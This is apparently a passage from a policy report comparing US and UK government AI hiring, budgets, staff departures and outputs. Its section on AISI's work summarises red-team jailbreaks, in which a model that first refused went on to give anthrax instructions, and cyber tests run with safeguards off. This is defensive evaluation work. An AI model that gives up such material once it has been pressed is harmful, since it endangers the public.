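| AI talent surge | March 2024 | 172 or more | Hires since October 2023 | 500 or more additional hires by September 2025 |
| AI talent surge | July 2024 | More than 200 | Hires since October 2023 | As above |
| AI talent surge | October 2024 | About 250 | Hires since October 2023 | As above |
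| i.AI | November 2023 | 30 | Staff at launch | – |
| i.AI | September 2024 | 43 | Full-time equivalent staff | 70 |
| i.AI | June 2025 | 46 | Staff | 70 |
| i.AI | Mid-2026 | About 60 | Staff | 70 |
| AISI | 2026 | More than 100 | Technical staff only | – |
| Tech Force | May 2026 | About 200 | People hired | 1,000 |
| Tech Force | May 2026 | About 10 | People onboarded | 1,000 |
| Tech Force | June 2026 | About 60 | People onboarded | 1,000 |
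| Tech Force | November 2026 | About 500 | People onboarded | 1,000 |

Agencies planned to hire 500 people for the surge on top of those they had already hired, as Government Executive's *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts* correctly reported. When the White House announced more than 200 hires in July 2024, Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far* mistakenly described the government as nearly halfway to 500.

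The task force's plan added up to at least 744 people: 172 already hired, 72 more through the technology fellowships by August 2024, and 500 more through agencies by September 2025. In July, the surge had reached about 27% of that total. Even the full plan would have left agencies short, since they told the task force they needed over 350 more people to meet their current needs.

LawAI's figure of about 250 by October 2024 is close to what the government would have had if the fellowships had met their targets and agencies had hired nobody else after March. More likely, agencies did hire some others and the fellowships fell short. The Digital Corps, for example, had planned to take 80 fellows of all kinds in 2024, and LawAI puts that year's cohort at 70. Trump revoked the order eight months before the surge was due to reach its goal of 500.

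The surge's totals come from agencies' own reports and include the broad AI-enabling category. The Tech Force figures are a weak measure of AI hiring because they count software engineers, data analysts and project managers whether or not they work on AI. The Tech Force brought in about 440 people between June and November, or nearly 90 a month, compared with about 34 a month in the surge's first five months. It was clearly the larger drive by then, but it may not have brought in more AI specialists.

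The gap between the number of people hired and the number onboarded matters most early in a programme. In May 2026 the Tech Force had hired 200 people, of whom 10 had started work. The surge's totals are for hires, and the task force did not say how many had started.

The British figures are mostly headcounts, which fall when people leave. i.AI grew by three people between September 2024 and June 2025, but it may have hired many more and lost almost as many. The figure of 30 at launch is also doubtful, because the unit was then advertising its first 30 posts and probably had fewer people at work.

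AISI's total is also a headcount, so it doesn't show how many people the institute had to recruit to reach that size. Still, in its first year AISI built a technical team about 40% as large as the surge's entire reported intake.

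## Who came, who stayed and what they produced

### The researchers AISI hired

AISI's senior researchers came mainly from AI companies and the University of Oxford. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist until 2026, had led AI safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had run OpenAI's governance team, according to AISI. Chris Summerfield, a research director, came from Oxford, as did Yarin Gal, who joined AISI's predecessor taskforce in 2023.

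In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving said he moved because safety research was progressing too slowly relative to AI. Competition pushed companies to put speed before caution, and he thought governments could help them coordinate. He also expected to achieve more at AISI than in a lab, because so few senior researchers did technical work connected to policy. All but one of the people he consulted agreed.

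Irving also had a more personal reason. Safety research inside a lab can also speed up AI development. He thought the benefits often justified the risk, but living with that argument day to day made him uneasy. He was writing partly to recruit others, so he had an incentive to make the job sound attractive.

Some of AISI's team leaders are young. Xander Davies, an American who studied at Harvard, was 25 when The New York Times described his work in May 2026. He chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco and leads its red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses in their safeguards.

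AISI also has leaders who know how government works. Nate Burnikell worked on the government's COVID-19 and Ukraine programmes before becoming head of safety at the original taskforce. He later led AISI's research and evaluation teams, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, and is now chief strategy officer.

### The Americans

The surge's recruits ranged from senior Innovation Fellows to early-career Digital Corps fellows. Homeland Security named the first ten members of its AI Corps in June 2024.

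Paul Christiano was probably the best-known AI researcher to join the US government in this period. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. He came from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded after leaving OpenAI in 2021. At OpenAI he had helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback. BABL AI's *New Leadership Team Announced for U.S. AI Safety Institute* listed him alongside a chief vision officer, an acting chief operating officer, a senior adviser and a head of international engagement. Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House official, was already director.

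The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has difficulty competing for AI researchers. New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the federal pay cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. That figure is total compensation, which may include company shares as well as salary.

### What each institute can spend

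The New York Times reported that AISI had £360 million in government funding and that CAISI would receive about $10 million in 2026. The figures are not comparable because the British one covers several years, which the newspaper did not specify.

DSIT (2025) planned to give AISI £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. That totals £306 million, so the larger figure probably includes money from before 2025. A fairer comparison uses £60 million a year, which is about $81 million at the exchange rate used earlier for salaries and roughly eight times CAISI's $10 million. AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities that cost more than £1.5 billion.

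CAISI's $10 million would pay about 50 people at the top of the General Schedule, with nothing left for benefits or computing. It may get some help from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but its own budget could hardly support a technical team as large as AISI's.

Politicians in both countries have proposed more support. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the House science committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would establish CAISI in law and authorise funding for it. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. In October the British government promised AISI another £120 million, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. If ministers spread that over three years, AISI's annual budget would rise to about £100 million.

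### The 2025 departures in the US

The U.S. Digital Service was one of the surge's four hiring routes. Trump renamed it the U.S. DOGE Service on 20 January 2025, the same day he revoked Biden's AI order. It became the base for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting drive associated with Elon Musk.

In February the administration dismissed about 40 of the service's original staff. Another 21 resigned together on 25 February, saying in a letter obtained by the Associated Press that they would not use their skills to compromise government systems or dismantle public services. Some of these roughly 60 people had joined long before the surge, so the total does not show how many surge recruits left.

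On 1 March the General Services Administration closed 18F, its in-house team of technologists who built software for other agencies. The government thus lost more of the people who could have worked with its AI recruits, although the surge had not hired through 18F.

Surge recruits in other agencies were vulnerable to dismissal because they were new. Most federal employees serve one or two years of probation, during which they have limited appeal rights. Agencies dismissed thousands of probationary staff in February 2025, when many people hired during the previous year would still have been on probation. Courts ordered some reinstatements. There is no official count of how many of the surge's roughly 250 recruits lost their jobs or resigned.

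Kelly also left the US AI Safety Institute that February and later joined Anthropic.

### Who left AISI

AISI also lost important people, though not through mass dismissals. Irving, its chief scientist, left in 2026 for family reasons and to return to the San Francisco Bay Area. In *Reflections on AISI* he called the job his favourite so far and said he would continue to advise the institute. He and former AISI alignment researchers then founded Resolution, a nonprofit that researches alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend).

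When Irving left DeepMind, he thought most of the technical safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, because they had the best access to advanced models. At AISI he concluded that independent organisations could do much more of it than he had assumed. That may help explain why he started a nonprofit instead of returning to a lab.

Leung left her full-time jobs as AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributed the change to "personal circumstances". She became AISI's vice-chair and an adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

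AISI has had three directors in less than three years. Oliver Ilott, the first, was promoted within DSIT in autumn 2025, and Adam Beaumont replaced him as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete, a government adviser and technology entrepreneur who had helped set up AISI, took over (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026)).

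The government kept some of these people's experience. Ilott became head of the AI Taskforce in August 2026, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported. Leung and Irving kept advisory roles, though a part-time adviser is a poor substitute for a full-time research leader. AISI was inviting expressions of interest from research directors that October.

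Less prominent staff have left too. Brigit Goebelbecker, who had worked on AISI's strategy for two years, became chief executive of a charity in October 2026, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*.

These are individual cases, and AISI has not published a turnover rate. More staff are likely to leave in 2027, when two-year appointments begin to end for the 15 people on the Civil Service Commission's mid-2025 list. AISI may renew some of these appointments, but it designed the jobs to be temporary.

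### What AISI produced

AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models. Its red team uses software to send a model thousands of prompts, looking for one that gets past its safeguards. In one session, a model first refused to help make anthrax and then supplied a list of materials and detailed instructions. The team also got hacking advice from a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours.

AISI tells the company about any weakness it finds so that the company can fix it. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that tests with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities in the companies' protections against biological misuse. It also reports 62,000 vulnerabilities from a project on AI agents with Grey Swan, a security company. The 62,000 figure is probably a count of successful attacks, many of which may have exploited the same flaw.

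Companies have their own red teams and outside testers, so they might have found some of these weaknesses without AISI. Davies said developers strengthen their systems in response to his team's reports, which is better evidence of an effect than the number of vulnerabilities found. But his account, like Beaumont's, comes from inside the institute.

AISI showed that it could work at short notice when Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Anthropic did not release Mythos publicly because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks. AISI was the only government body outside the US with access for safety testing, and six days after the announcement it published findings that security experts cited widely. Anthropic had already identified the danger, so AISI's contribution was an independent assessment that other governments could use.

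AISI's cyber tests also track how quickly models are improving. In spring 2026 its researchers found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had become much faster at completing a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. That December they reported that two newer OpenAI models had broken into a much harder network in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*). The conditions favoured the models, because the researchers had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore doesn't show how easily a criminal could use the public versions.

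In December 2025 AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests. It found that AI models had improved rapidly in cyber, biology, chemistry and software engineering, and that safeguards had also improved. AISI researchers also published a study in *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants, on how AI persuades people. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that evaluators in other countries, including the US, use AISI's testing software, Inspect. Since they could choose other software, this is good evidence that Inspect is useful.

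The institute has also influenced ministers and diplomats. In his first few days, Irving helped check the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, voluntary safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024. On 30 November 2026, Burnham read MPs part of a letter from AISI about companies using AI to build their next models (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). AISI also warned him that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

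AISI can advise ministers and companies, but it cannot order a company to hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made this criticism in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), where they praised AISI's work but noted that it depended on voluntary cooperation and a supply of talented staff. Companies do not tell AISI's researchers how they train their leading models, and AISI keeps much of its own research private, which makes its influence harder for outsiders to judge.

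In September 2026 the White House asked frontier labs to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Its skilled staff could do little about the interruption, because British law gives them no right to test the models and only Parliament can change the law.

### What i.AI produced

Redbox, an i.AI tool that summarises official documents, was available to more than 3,100 civil servants in the year to spring 2025. By April, about 2,000 were using it each month, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Fudzilla. That is nearly two-thirds of those with access, a respectable share for an optional tool, but it does not measure how much time they saved. Civil servants could also have used commercial AI assistants for much of the same work.

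The evidence for Consult, i.AI's tool for sorting consultation responses, is a little more direct. In a pilot, officials left its work unchanged in 60% of cases and changed the rest, so the tool still needed human checking. It could still save time if correcting its work is faster than sorting every response by hand.

In May 2025 the government projected that using Consult across government could save 75,000 days of analysis a year, worth about £20 million in staff costs. Ministers also linked i.AI to a target of up to £45 billion a year, which is 9,000 times what the unit spent in 2024–25. That figure came from an estimate of what digitising the whole public sector might be worth, so it is not much use for judging i.AI's own performance.

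By July 2026 Redbox and Consult were in active use across departments, according to DSIT's annual report. In survey results from the same report, 57% of DSIT staff said AI tools saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 27% across the civil service. These savings are self-reported and cover AI tools in general, only some of which i.AI made.

### What the surge produced

The achievements of the surge's recruits are harder to identify because most joined agencies that already had staff and plans. The main federal policy on AI from this period was OMB's March 2024 memo, which required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and adopt safeguards for AI that affected people's rights or safety. Biden's order had given OMB 150 days to write the memo, so OMB would have issued it without the surge's recruits. New staff may have helped agencies carry it out. Trump's OMB replaced the memo in April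 2025 but kept the chief AI officer role.

Homeland Security's three generative AI pilots are the clearest practical example. One helped investigators search and summarise reports, another helped local governments draft plans to reduce disaster damage, and the third let immigration officers practise interviews with a simulated applicant. The department published lessons from the pilots in January 2025 as a guide for other public bodies.

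The department had announced the pilots in March 2024, three months before it named the first members of its AI Corps, so the corps cannot be credited with the original plan, though its members may have improved the tools. The U.S. Digital Service also helped, but it had existed for nearly a decade before the surge and could have offered some help without it.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the early work on Biden's order in September 2024 and found that agencies had met all 13 of the management and staffing requirements it checked. These were procedural steps, such as setting up the task force. The office did not check whether the new recruits had improved public services.
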